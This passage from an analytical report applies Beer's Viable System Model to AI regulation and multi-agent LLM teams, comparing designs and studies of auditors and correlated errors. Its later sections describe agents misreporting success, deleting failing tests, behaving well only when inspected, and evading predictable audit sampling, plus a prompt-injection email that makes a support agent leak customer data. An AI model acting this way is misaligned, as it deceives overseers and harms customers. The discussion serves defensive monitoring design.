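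*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that a regulator can control a legal condition only if somebody can measure it, a channel carries the measurement, a decision rule applies to it, and an intervention follows.

For the triage program, the measure could be the share of urgent patients whom it wrongly sends to the back of the queue. Suppose it does this to 24 of 400 urgent patients over 75, or 6 per cent, and to 20 of 1,000 younger ones, or 2 per cent, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that hospitals report these figures every month and the regulator suspends any program whose ratio exceeds 2. The regulator would suspend this program, but it would stay in use in a neighbouring country with a limit of 4.

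Beer's model helps with the reporting channel, since it would prompt either regulator to ask who collects the figures and how an alarm reaches the board. It doesn't determine the measure, the limit or the penalty. Even with every function in the model working, one regulator could suspend the program while the other let it continue. Choosing between their limits requires judging how much harm to older patients is acceptable and what would happen to all patients if the hospitals had to sort them without the program.

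A threshold can be measurable and still be a poor indicator of risk. The AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train them. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether this is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for judging a model's risk. The regulator's System 4 could reasonably review such thresholds, though nothing in the Viable System Model determines what should replace them.

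Two methods from studies of other organizations could make the diagnosis easier to check. *Identification of Organisational Pathologies*, by Cardoso Castro and Espinosa, combines the VSM with social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. A map of contacts between the health and employment offices would give better evidence of a missing channel than impressions from interviews. *A Methodological Proposal for the Complementarity of the SSM and the VSM* proposes a six-step procedure that includes a questionnaire for detecting pathologies. If two analysts diagnosed the same regulator differently, the questionnaire could at least help them find where they disagree.

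People can also specify what to look for without Beer's vocabulary. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls for institutions that can detect change (observability) and revise their policy instruments (adaptability). It lists what they should observe, including investment, the concentration of infrastructure, technical capabilities and effects on jobs. For an official setting up System 4, this list is more immediately useful than the instruction to watch the environment.

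### Other applications and official use

Other VSM specialists have written more about society and the environment than about regulating AI. Schwaninger's *Organizing for sustainability* had already used Beer's recursion to divide a problem into individual, organizational, local-regional and worldwide levels. Espejo, who was operations director of the Chilean project Cybersyn, reflects in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) on how the project shaped his later work on managing complexity.

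*Shaping Collaborative Ecosystems for Tomorrow*, a collection edited by Perko, Espejo and Reyes (2026), has chapters on AI, but none of its 23 chapter titles concerns AI regulation. In it, Espejo writes about collaboration in policy, Espinosa and Walker about self-governance, and Schwaninger and his co-authors about water and global warming.

AI is now a regular subject at Metaphorum, a network that develops Beer's work. Metaphorum (2025) asked in a conference title whether humans were at risk in an age of "Alien Intelligence". A session there, described in Metaphorum's *Bridging VSM and AI* (2025), invited participants to debate how the VSM could reduce the risk that AI centralizes power, and to draft protocols for using AI responsibly alongside the VSM. Metaphorum's *Conference 2026* again listed AI's effect on viable systems as a theme. None of these announcements contains a finished design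 for a regulator.

A limited search found no government or standards body that has adopted the VSM for AI, though it didn't cover the catalogues of standards organizations such as ISO. *Governance for intelligent organizations* (2018) reports that case studies and a large-scale empirical study support the model's value in governance, but it concerns organizations in general.

Chakraborty's *Beyond the Questionnaire* describes the British government's own methods for assessing AI systems before departments use them, which include questionnaires, a government playbook, a standard for recording algorithms, and assessments of the effects on data protection and equality. The paper proposes a model for continuous assurance of public-sector systems. An official working through Perez Rios's third stage might reach a similar conclusion by asking who inspects the triage program once the hospitals are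 using it.

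## What the proposals share and what has been tested

The designs based on Beer's model agree about which functions an organization needs, but they assign those functions to very different things.

| Design | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 3\* | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViableOS | One agent per operating unit | Coordinator agent | Optimizer agent | Auditor agent with read-only access | Scout agent | Guardian agent, which prepares decisions for a human |
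| Strix | Tool calls | Git, a lock, step-by-step reasoning | Priority list, project files, capped subscription | None listed | Scheduled scans | Texts on persona and values; a check on each message |
| vsm | Tools | Turn-taking | Budgets and policies; choice of the next step | None | None | Purpose and fixed rules |
| cybernetic-amcp | Message handling | Sharing out of slots | Rate limiter | Counted under System 3 | Choice of LLM provider; memory of conversations | Stored policies |
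| CASE | The agents | No separate layer | Part of the supervision layer | Part of the supervision layer | None | Part of the supervision layer |
| FIELD STATION | Four lines of work | Shared instructions | A role that alternates between partners | Raw feedback and accounts | People, with AI collecting signals | The two partners |

Two other proposals don't fit the table. Kontra assigns Systems 4 and 5 to a single governance centre, and Perez Rios provides questions to ask about existing institutions instead of components to build.

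The proposals differ most in how they implement System 2. ViableOS uses an agent that reads messages and looks for conflicts, while Kellogg uses Git and a lock, and also counts the model's own reasoning as part of System 2. These mechanisms fail in different ways, since a coordinator agent can misread a message and Git can't detect a contradiction in meaning. A designer could therefore learn little about one mechanism from a study showing that another helped.

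The same part can also fit more than one system. Kellogg assigns the queue to which his coding agent, Lumen, adds its own jobs to System 2 because it keeps jobs from getting entangled, but notes that it could be System 3, since Lumen uses it to allocate its own resources. He assigns the model call that checks Strix's messages to System 5, though it does much the same work as an auditor. In Delta Confidence's *The Incomplete Agent*, System 2 reports that two models disagree about the chance of a recession, and System 3 catches a portfolio agent that buys shares while the research agent forecasts a fall. ViableOS would assign both contradictions to System 2.

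### Why the labels matter

Enderle calls all six of his functions necessary, and Kellogg writes that agents without the upper functions aren't viable. Both claims have the same weakness as Beer's own theorem, because a defender can explain away any result. If the dental company runs well for a year without an auditor, the defender can count the founder's occasional glance at the booking page as System 3\*. If it has an auditor and fails anyway, the defender can say the auditor was too weak.

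Beer presented the model as a tool for diagnosis, and matching functions to its systems imprecisely does little harm for that purpose. If a founder asks who checks the coding agents' reports and finds that nobody does, that is useful to know whichever system the check belongs to.

An engineering claim has to be stricter. Telling a founder "this team needs an auditor" means recommending that they pay for another agent and predicting that the team will do worse without it. To test that prediction, the designer has to specify beforehand which part counts as the auditor, which faults it should catch, and roughly how many more would get through without it. Once the test has started, the designer can't decide that the founder's glance at the booking page counts as System 3\*, the model's audit function.

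### A survey of companies

Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, tried to refute Beer's claim with data from human organizations. They analysed 261 questionnaires they had handed out at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria. Managers rated how well developed each function was in their company or unit. Because viability is hard to measure with a questionnaire, they used organizational culture as a proxy, with scales such as open to closed and modest to arrogant.

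Stronger Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 were associated with a more "viable" culture, but a stronger System 3 was not. Its coefficient was −0.06 for all firms and −0.19 for small ones, and only the second was significant at the 5 per cent level. Schwaninger and Scheef rejected the hypothesis for System 3, then suggested that their questions had missed new forms of central management, such as virtual teams. They may be right, but they concluded that the data corroborate the theory without counting the negative coefficient against it, even though a positive one would have counted in its favour.

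The survey has other weaknesses as a test of survival. The same manager rated both the functions and the culture, so someone proud of the firm could score both highly. The sample had no failed companies to compare with the survivors. According to the published counts, 212 organizations had no function that scored above 3 out of 5, and these were still operating. (The counts add up to 353, more than the 349 completed questionnaires, so the figure is approximate at best.)

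Some of the functions were also hard to tell apart. System 3\* was not statistically distinguishable from System 3, and in an earlier survey of startups by Crisan Tran, entrepreneurs struggled to distinguish Systems 3, 4 and 5. If managers can't agree on which function is which in their own firms, designers of agents will probably have the same trouble.

### The strongest evidence for each AI proposal

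The table below uses five grades. A concept describes an idea, and a specification gives enough detail to build it. Running code implements at least part of the design. Reported use means the builders describe what happened when they ran the code. A controlled comparison runs the same tasks with and without the design.

| Proposal | Best grade | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perez Rios | Concept | His AI examples are hypothetical |
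| Spec-Driven Organization | Concept | No trial |
| FIELD STATION | Specification | One partner's plan |
| cybernetic-amcp | Specification, partly coded | Many placeholders; no account of a run |
| ViableOS | Running code | Its 245 software tests cover the generator, not a team at work |
| vsm and airb | Running code | Few users |
| CASE | Reported use | Unnamed platforms; its three studies don't test supervision |
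| Strix | Reported use | Accounts by the builder and the agent |
| Viable System Generator | Reported use | Accounts by the builder and the agent |

None of the proposals reaches the top grade. Searches of research preprints and the web found no ablation or benchmark of an AI design based on Beer's model. Strix's experiments with identity text come closest, but they tested small models without the other functions. The two Salford studies measured a language model's output but used Beer's model only to interpret the results.

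Kellogg thinks the jump from ChatGPT to viable systems is about as big as the jump from no AI to ChatGPT, and says that Lumen completes entire software projects. He gives no measurements, and his agents also have tools, a lasting memory and a way to start work unprompted. An agent with those three things but not built on Beer's model might do just as well. Werner is more doubtful about his own library, and wonders on his blog, Works on My Machine, whether he has over-engineered something that could have been a simple script.

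### What more structure does to a team

Studies of LLM teams that don't mention Beer give some indirect evidence. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the prompts and tools the same. In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. A centralized team has an orchestrator that divides the task and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

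The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team took over.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

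In five of the six rows, the team with an orchestrator did better than a team without one, which fits Beer's view that units working together need something to coordinate them. But the centralized team clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis, and the average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent. Beer's model can guide what a designer adds to a system with several agents, but it doesn't show that the system should have several.

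The records of individual runs explain much of the difference. Three agents can separately study a company's regulatory news, official filings and operations, and a fourth can combine their findings. But building a stone wall in Minecraft takes one agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, and the messages used up effort that the task needed.

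Decentralized teams did somewhat better than centralized ones on web research (+9 per cent) and office tasks (+6 per cent), so central control isn't always the best way to coordinate. The hybrid team, which comes closest to having all of Beer's functions, averaged 44 turns per task, against 7 for a single agent, and succeeded slightly less often. Coordination failures such as misread messages affected 12.4 per cent of its work, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralized teams.

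Turns also rose faster than the number of agents, *n*. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

By this formula, the eight agents in a ViableOS package for a firm with three units would need about 109 turns, about 15 times as many as a single agent. Nobody has tested the formula on a team whose units may write only to a coordinator, so the true number could be much lower.

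Some of the main findings in Kim and colleagues' paper are weaker than they look. The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63 per cent of tasks compared with 53 per cent).

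Their rule of thumb is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust result, but the regression term for it lost significance when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The finding that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better remained significant. The rule has more support from a separate check on two benchmarks, where it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The office tasks are an exception, because debate still helped even though a single agent already solved 63 per cent of them.

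The paper also says that every arrangement had the same token budget. Yet single agents had almost the same success rate as centralized teams and three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the teams must have used tokens outside the budget.

### Where teams go wrong

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues read through records of failed work. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they examined seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks and often found minimal gains over a single agent. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds. About 42 per cent came from how people had specified the system, for example through vague roles or no rule for when to stop, and 37 per cent came from agents misunderstanding or not informing each other. The rest concerned checking and ending the work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that their published data now include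 over 1,600 records.

It is uncertain whether the three groups correspond to faults in Systems 5, 2 and 3\*, because a missing stopping rule could as easily belong to System 3. The attempted repairs are more informative. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of the study tried clearer roles and better orchestration and found that these were not enough. ViableOS may have the same problem, since it consists largely of written roles and procedures.

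Discussion between agents can cause mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to coding. Most of the problems were in how the agents corrected each other and reached agreement, and many errors appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Sometimes a correct minority adopted the majority's wrong answer. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to measure how often discussion corrects a wrong answer. The findings suggest that an auditor should inspect the work and record a verdict before reading anyone else's opinion of it.

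The best size for a team of agents depends on what one measures. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building web applications at about eight agents, because tokens per agent were lowest at that size. But total token use kept rising as agents were added, and low use per agent doesn't mean that the finished application took fewer tokens or was better.

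### A factory game as a test

Most benchmarks end when the agent submits its answer, which leaves System 4 with little to do. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) proposes a test that keeps running, based on the video game Factorio. The player starts by mining ore by hand and gradually builds an automated factory with conveyor belts, trains and power stations. The factory makes "science packs", which the player uses to unlock new technology.

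Kant uses Beer to explain what the game would test:

| System | In Factorio |
|---|---|
| 1 | Miners, furnaces and assembling machines |
| 2 | Belts and splitters that keep machines supplied |
| 3 | Watching output and moving resources to where they run short |
| 4 | Choosing research and planning new mines |
| 5 | Setting the mission, such as a rocket launch by a certain time |

He focuses mainly on the tension between Systems 3 and 4. A factory built tightly around one product is efficient but hard to change, while spare capacity uses resources without bringing any benefit until something goes wrong. He extends Ashby's law over time, so that a system has to increase its variety before new disturbances arrive and should reduce it when the extra variety is no longer needed.

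The proposed score is science packs per minute. Kant gives ranges of up to about 30 for novices, 30 to 200 for intermediate players, and 200 to 1,000 or more for advanced players. A second player, human or AI, would act as evaluator and disrupt production, for instance by cutting the power or ore supply, to see whether the agent could adapt.

Those disruptions are essential because the score by itself rewards System 3. Suppose one factory makes 120 packs a minute but stops for an hour when its only power station fails, while another makes 100 and slows to 80 for that hour. Over three hours with one failure, the first makes 14,400 packs and the second 16,800. Without the failure, the first would have made 21,600 and the second 18,000. The result therefore depends on how often the evaluator cuts the power, and Kant doesn't say how to set that frequency.

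This position paper reports no experiments. A single agent could play the whole game, so a high score wouldn't show that Beer's structure had helped. The mapping omits System 3\*, the audit function, which would have little to do anyway because the game's displays report production truthfully. To test an auditor, the evaluator would have to falsify some of the reports that agents send each other.

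### Removing one function at a time

An ablation study could settle much of this. The dental company's agents would attempt a large set of tasks as a full team, then repeat them with one function removed. The experimenters would plant a fault in each task so that every function had something to catch.

| Function removed | Planted fault | What should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Two agents need different values for one setting | Changes that undo each other |
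| System 3 | A minor job can absorb the whole budget | Urgent work left unfinished |
| System 3\* | An agent reports that a failed test passed | False reports that reach the founder |
| System 4 | A supplier announces a change that will break the app | Failures on the date of the change |
| System 5 | Speed conflicts with privacy, and the company's purpose favours privacy | Choices that favour speed |

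When a role is removed, whether the predicted failure occurs matters more than whether overall success falls. If removing the auditor lets false reports through but has little effect on conflicting changes, the auditor was doing its assigned job. If removing any role makes every result slightly worse, the cause may simply be that the team has one fewer agent.

Parts of this have precedents. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team of agents that answers questions from public data. Its developers removed one agent at a time and let the orchestrator fill the gap. When judges compared the reports, teams without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. But all four removed agents did primary work, so the experiment tested only parts of System 1. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out how to vary the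 management side instead. The experimenter keeps the model, role instructions and tools fixed and changes who may send messages to whom, who decides, how the team combines its results and when it stops.

The token budget has to stay fixed too. If the auditor normally uses 5,000 of 100,000 tokens, the team without it should still get 100,000, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of a smaller budget. Another agent, such as the optimizer, may take over the auditor's work, for example by rerunning tests. The experimenters should record this and count it as evidence that the team didn't need a separate auditor.

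*Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) compared three versions of each mechanism in Operon, a framework for agents modelled on living cells: the complete mechanism, one without the feature being tested, and the simple alternative that a competent engineer would try first. The third version tests whether something simpler would work as well, which removing the feature can't show. In simulations without any LLM, Operon's energy budget served every critical request when demand came in bursts, while a plain counter served 39.8 per cent.

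The version of Operon without its extra regulator also served every critical request, so the regulator didn't improve that result. Under slowly growing demand, the regulator reduced the share of operations completed from 99.6 to 97.9 per cent. The comparison with the plain counter wasn't quite fair, since Operon's budget refilled every ten steps and the counter's didn't. An ablation of Beer's functions should give the simple alternative the same resources. For the coordinator agent, that alternative could be version control and a shared calendar.

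Such an experiment needs many tasks. Suppose the full team succeeds on 70 per cent and the team without an auditor on 60 per cent. Experimenters usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting one that is. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of tasks in each condition is

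n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)²

= 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353.

At 353 runs per condition, testing the full team and five reduced ones would take 2,118 runs, and comparing them with a single agent or simple alternatives would take more. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their benchmarks, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 40 points but not one of 10. Running 353 full games of Factorio per condition would be impractical because players often spend dozens of hours on a factory, so the experimenters would have to start each run from a half-built one.

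Experimenters testing an auditor should plant faults instead of waiting for them to occur. If one task in twenty contains a false report, removing the auditor can lower overall success by at most 5 percentage points, and detecting a drop from 70 to 65 per cent takes about 1,370 tasks per condition.

Running the same tasks in every condition can reduce the number of tasks needed, because the experimenters can look only at those where the two teams had different results. If the results differ on 20 per cent of tasks, about 150 tasks are enough to detect the 10-point gap. Testing five functions requires more tasks, because making five comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. Cutting that accepted risk to 1 per cent for each comparison raises the original 353 to about 526.

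## Components that may fail, deceive or be compromised

Removing an auditor from a team measures the value of auditing only if the auditor was competent. Auditors that run on language models make mistakes, and so do coordinators, managers and guardians. Any of these components can fail because it makes an honest mistake, shares an error with whoever checks it, deliberately misreports, or has been taken over by an outsider.

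### Four kinds of untrustworthy component

Signalstack, the developer who commented on Enderle's February post, finds that agents consistently overstate their success. They report a clean deployment when it took three retries, or report an email as sent when delivery failed. Enderle replied that such an agent isn't lying, because it considers the final state a success. The agent makes this **honest error** whether or not anyone is checking.

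In a **shared error**, the checker makes the same mistake as the worker. Suppose the dental company's coding agent and its auditor have both learned an outdated rule about how long a practice must keep patient records. The auditor will then approve a program that deletes the records too early.

**Deliberate misreporting** includes deleting a failing test and reporting that every test passes. A designer does not need to settle whether a language model can intend to deceive. In practice, deliberate misreporting differs from honest error because the agent may behave better when it expects a check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research organization METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This count does not measure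 how often such behaviour happens.

The last kind is **compromise by outside input**. An email to the dental company might contain a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, and the support agent might follow it, even if the agent had worked without fault until then.

| Kind | Function that should respond | What the proposals specify |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | System 3\* compares the report with the work; System 3 orders a correction | ViableOS: check the work itself, then retry, revert or block |
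| Shared error | System 3\*, with evidence the unit did not use | ViableOS: another provider's model. FIELD STATION: a separate model and separate instructions. CASE: varied models |
| Deliberate misreporting | Unannounced System 3\* checks; System 3 withdraws permissions | ViableOS: a read-only auditor. CASE: power to stop agents |
| Compromise | System 2 controls shared memory; System 3 limits permissions; an alarm reaches System 5 | ViableOS: limits on tools. CASE: limits on tools, labelled memory, isolated groups |

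Beer did not sort faults this way, so the middle column is an interpretation of his model. Honest error is the easiest of the four to deal with. After each cycle of work, signalstack runs an ordinary program that checks whether the file changed and whether the outside service confirmed the request. This check doesn't need a second language model, and signalstack counts it among the most worthwhile changes to the set-up.

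### What inspection assumes about the inspector

Beer's own safeguard against bad reports is System 3\*, which bypasses them through occasional inspections. Beer warned in *Appendix Diagnosing the System* (1985) that people were more likely to misinterpret Systems 2 and 3\* than any other part of the model.

The safeguard works only if the inspector understands the work, can examine it without the unit's help, and has no reason to hide what it finds. The inspector must also make different mistakes from the unit. Human organizations meet this condition in part because the inspector has a different history from the people being inspected, but they still have to make sure inspectors are competent. Espejo, who worked with Colombia's National Audit Office on a form of auditing related to Beer's model, describes workshops that trained hundreds of auditors.

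An LLM auditor may run on the same model as the unit it inspects, and so have the same training. For much of an agent's work, the auditor also has only a log to inspect, whereas a factory inspector can look at a steel rod. The agent may have written that log itself, as Strix does with its journal.

### ViableOS's auditor

Enderle calls the audit function a "hallucination firewall". In the configuration for his own firm, the auditor reads the last five commits (saved changes to the code) and checks whether the tests passed. It also compares the website's claims with the features the firm has built, and searches the agents' prompts and logs for patient data. According to philipp-lm, the auditor has read-only access and automatically runs on a model from a different provider than the operating units use, to prevent "correlated hallucinations".

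Read-only access stops the auditor from changing what it inspects and limits the harm a compromised auditor can do. It also stops the auditor from rerunning the tests, unless it gets a separate copy of the code. Without that copy, the auditor may have to accept the coding agent's own test log.

The choice of commits is predictable, so a coding agent that knew the rule could hide a bad commit by following it with five trivial ones. Choosing at random from all the commits since the last audit would remove this weakness with almost no extra work.

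If the auditor uses another provider's model and patient data has leaked into the logs, the auditor will send that data to a second company when it reads them. The firm could avoid this by running the auditor on its own computers with one of the local models ViableOS supports. When an agent's usual model fails, ViableOS switches it to a substitute, possibly from another provider. A coding agent might then end up with the auditor's provider, so the program has to check after every switch that the two still use different providers.

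### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the third expected by chance. Having the same developer raised this rate by only 2 percentage points, and by 7 points in a second collection of 349 models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so upgrading both the agents and the auditor may leave them more likely to make the same mistakes.

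A panel of auditors would help less than you would expect from its size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

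The closest test of ViableOS's rule with recent models comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs, and were right about 92 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. If two judges each err with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

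*p* + ρ(1 − *p*) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

A second company's model would approve about 60 of every 100 wrong choices, compared with 8 if the models' errors were independent. Changing provider made little difference, since the correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The 60 per cent figure is only a rough guide to what an auditor would miss, because these judges all answered the same question, while an auditor can also look for evidence.

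A less capable auditor makes mistakes that overlap less with those of the model it checks. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 89 per cent for six leading ones. From these figures, a small model would repeat about 43 per cent of a leading model's errors, whereas a second leading model would repeat about half. The small model would also dispute a third of the leading model's correct answers. In harder work, even this slight advantage may disappear. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models check advanced mathematics, found that Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the answers of stronger models.

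An auditor that is not a language model may still make the same mistakes as language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) still gives a good reason not to let a model check itself. In the study, models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. Each model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient it was in general. ViableOS's rule does prevent this form of self-approval.

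Checking output against fresh evidence may matter more than using a model from a different provider. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check output from the same model when it looks up a source again, repeats a calculation or concentrates on one disputed claim. In the dental company, an auditor that reads the current law on patient records could catch the out-of-date rule even if it runs on the coding agent's model, while an auditor from another provider that relies on its memory might miss it.

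### Who acts on the finding

An audit also has to change somebody's decision. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, studied this in 12,804 runs of three-agent teams. They planted an error in the first agent's answer, the second agent audited it, and the third made the final decision. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the tasks came from the benchmarks GAIA (general research questions), Multi-Challenge (long conversations) and SWE-bench (software repairs).

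On GAIA, when Gemini produced the error, a Claude auditor identified it about 99 per cent of the time. The error still survived in 91.7 per cent of runs when Gemini made the final decision, compared with 23.9 per cent when Claude did.

Their data also allow a direct test of ViableOS's rule. The table below shows how often the error survived when the same model produced it and made the decision, and only the auditor changed.

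| Producer and decider | Auditor | GAIA | Multi-Challenge | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 94.0% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini | Claude | 91.7% | 99.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT | GPT | 22.9% | 32.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT | Claude | 31.2% | 34.2% | 60.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 24.3% | 4.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude | Gemini | 33.2% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

Using an auditor from another provider reduced the survival of errors in four of the nine comparisons and increased it in five. The clear reductions were in software repairs by Gemini and GPT. Some of the increases came from using a worse auditor. On Multi-Challenge, for example, Gemini identified Claude's errors only 52 per cent of the time. But on GAIA, more errors survived even though Claude audited GPT slightly more accurately than GPT audited itself.

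Shehata and Li also claim a law by which adding agents makes an error more stable in teams dominated by one model family. Their experiments don't test this, because all their teams had three agents. Their formula also includes a factor that roughly doubles the error rate in some teams, but this factor comes from a mistake in the calculation. In the all-Gemini team on GAIA, the decider overruled a correct audit in 60.1 per cent of all runs and followed a wrong one in 33.9 per cent. These add up to the 94.0 per cent in the table without the factor. The formula needs to use how often the decider overruled the audit when it was correct (60.1/66.1, or 91 per cent) and how often it followed the audit when it was wrong (100 per cent), but Shehata and Li used the shares of all runs.

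The raw percentages are still useful, but a program counted an error as surviving if it found a planted marker in the final answer. Agents may respond differently to their own mistakes.

This matters for ViableOS because Enderle describes two routes for an audit finding. His configuration sends every failure straight to a human. In a reply to signalstack, he instead proposes sending findings to the System 3 optimizer, which would judge how serious they are. The optimizer would have the agent retry a recoverable failure. It would revert a wrong output that had done no lasting harm and note it in the human's weekly digest. If customer data, production or spending were involved, it would block the action and tell the human at once.

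Having the optimizer sort the auditor's findings saves the founder from constant interruptions, but it also lets the optimizer decide what happens to them. If the optimizer runs on a model that tends to overrule corrections, even a good auditor may achieve little. The published rule about providers separates the auditor from the operating units but doesn't mention the optimizer. An ordinary program could send any finding that involves customer data to the founder before the optimizer assesses it.

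### A thousand outputs

Suppose the dental company's agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the auditor inspects a random 20 per cent. On average, the 200 inspected outputs contain 20 of the errors, so even a perfect auditor would leave 80 undiscovered. The last column shows the founder's estimate of the total number of errors, which assumes that the auditor misses 10 per cent of the errors in the outputs it inspects.

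| Situation | Errors inspected | Errors caught | Errors left | Founder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor misses 10% | 20 | 18 | 82 | 18/(0.2 × 0.9) = 100 |
| Auditor misses 60% | 20 | 8 | 92 | 8/(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 44 |
| Unit behaves well only when inspected | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The weaker auditor catches fewer errors and makes the agents look more than twice as reliable as they are. A 60 per cent miss rate is not especially pessimistic, since it matches the calculation above for leading models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that a GPT reviewer found only 40 per cent of the errors in code, and that the most capable reviewer running on a different model found 58 per cent of factual errors. Inspecting 40 per cent of the outputs with the weaker auditor would catch 16 errors, still fewer than the better auditor catches by inspecting 20 per cent.

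In the last row, the unit can tell which outputs the auditor will inspect and keeps all 100 errors out of them. Correcting for the auditor's miss rate doesn't help, because the sample no longer represents the other outputs. The company has to choose the sample after the unit has finished its work, and the unit must not be able to predict or influence the choice.

Inspection is more likely to reveal repeated misconduct than to stop a single disaster. The better auditor has an 18 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.9) of catching any one bad output. If a unit deletes failing tests on ten separate occasions, that auditor has an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of catching it at least once, and the weaker auditor has a 57 per cent chance. An action that could ruin the company therefore needs a check every time, before it takes effect.

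### When the fault is in the checking functions

ViableOS sends every message between operating units through its System 2 coordinator. If the coordinator drops a warning, the sender may assume that it arrived. A unit that suspects a problem would also have to report it through System 2, where the escalation path for operational problems starts. A compromised coordinator could send a false instruction to every unit. Ordinary message software that stores each original message and requires a receipt would let an auditor compare what one agent sent with what another received.

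When an auditor reports no findings, there may be no faults to find, or the auditor may have stopped working. It should therefore also report what it inspected, and the founder can test it by planting faults. An auditor may also report too many faults that aren't real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, only 36 per cent of the faults that the GPT reviewer reported in code were real. At that rate, the founder would read nearly two false reports for every real one and might soon stop reading them.

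A fault in System 5 can spread to every agent that works from its text. Suppose a compromised agent changes "patient privacy above everything" to put speed first. Uncompromised agents may then follow the new rule, and an auditor that takes its standards from the same file will find that they comply. Strix can already rewrite its own values. A designer can keep the approved text where no agent can edit it and have a program compare it with the working copies.

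Alarms have a similar weakness, because a compromised unit is unlikely to report itself. philipp-lm lets any agent send an alarm directly to System 5 or the human, which helps if another agent notices the trouble. A program can also monitor a regular signal from each unit and raise the alarm when the signal stops, but that misses a unit that keeps sending the signal while it leaks records. To catch such a unit, the alarm has to be triggered by something the unit can't control, such as the volume of patient data leaving the server.

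ViableOS relies heavily on written rules, which may guide an agent that makes honest mistakes. But the agent has to apply the rules itself, so they can't be relied on if it is evading them or obeying somebody else's. Withholding passwords and tools from the agent still works in that case.

### Hostile input

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) treats hostile input as a possible strain on all four of its layers at once. It does not cover ordinary software security, such as logins, updates and penetration tests, which it assumes the company already has.

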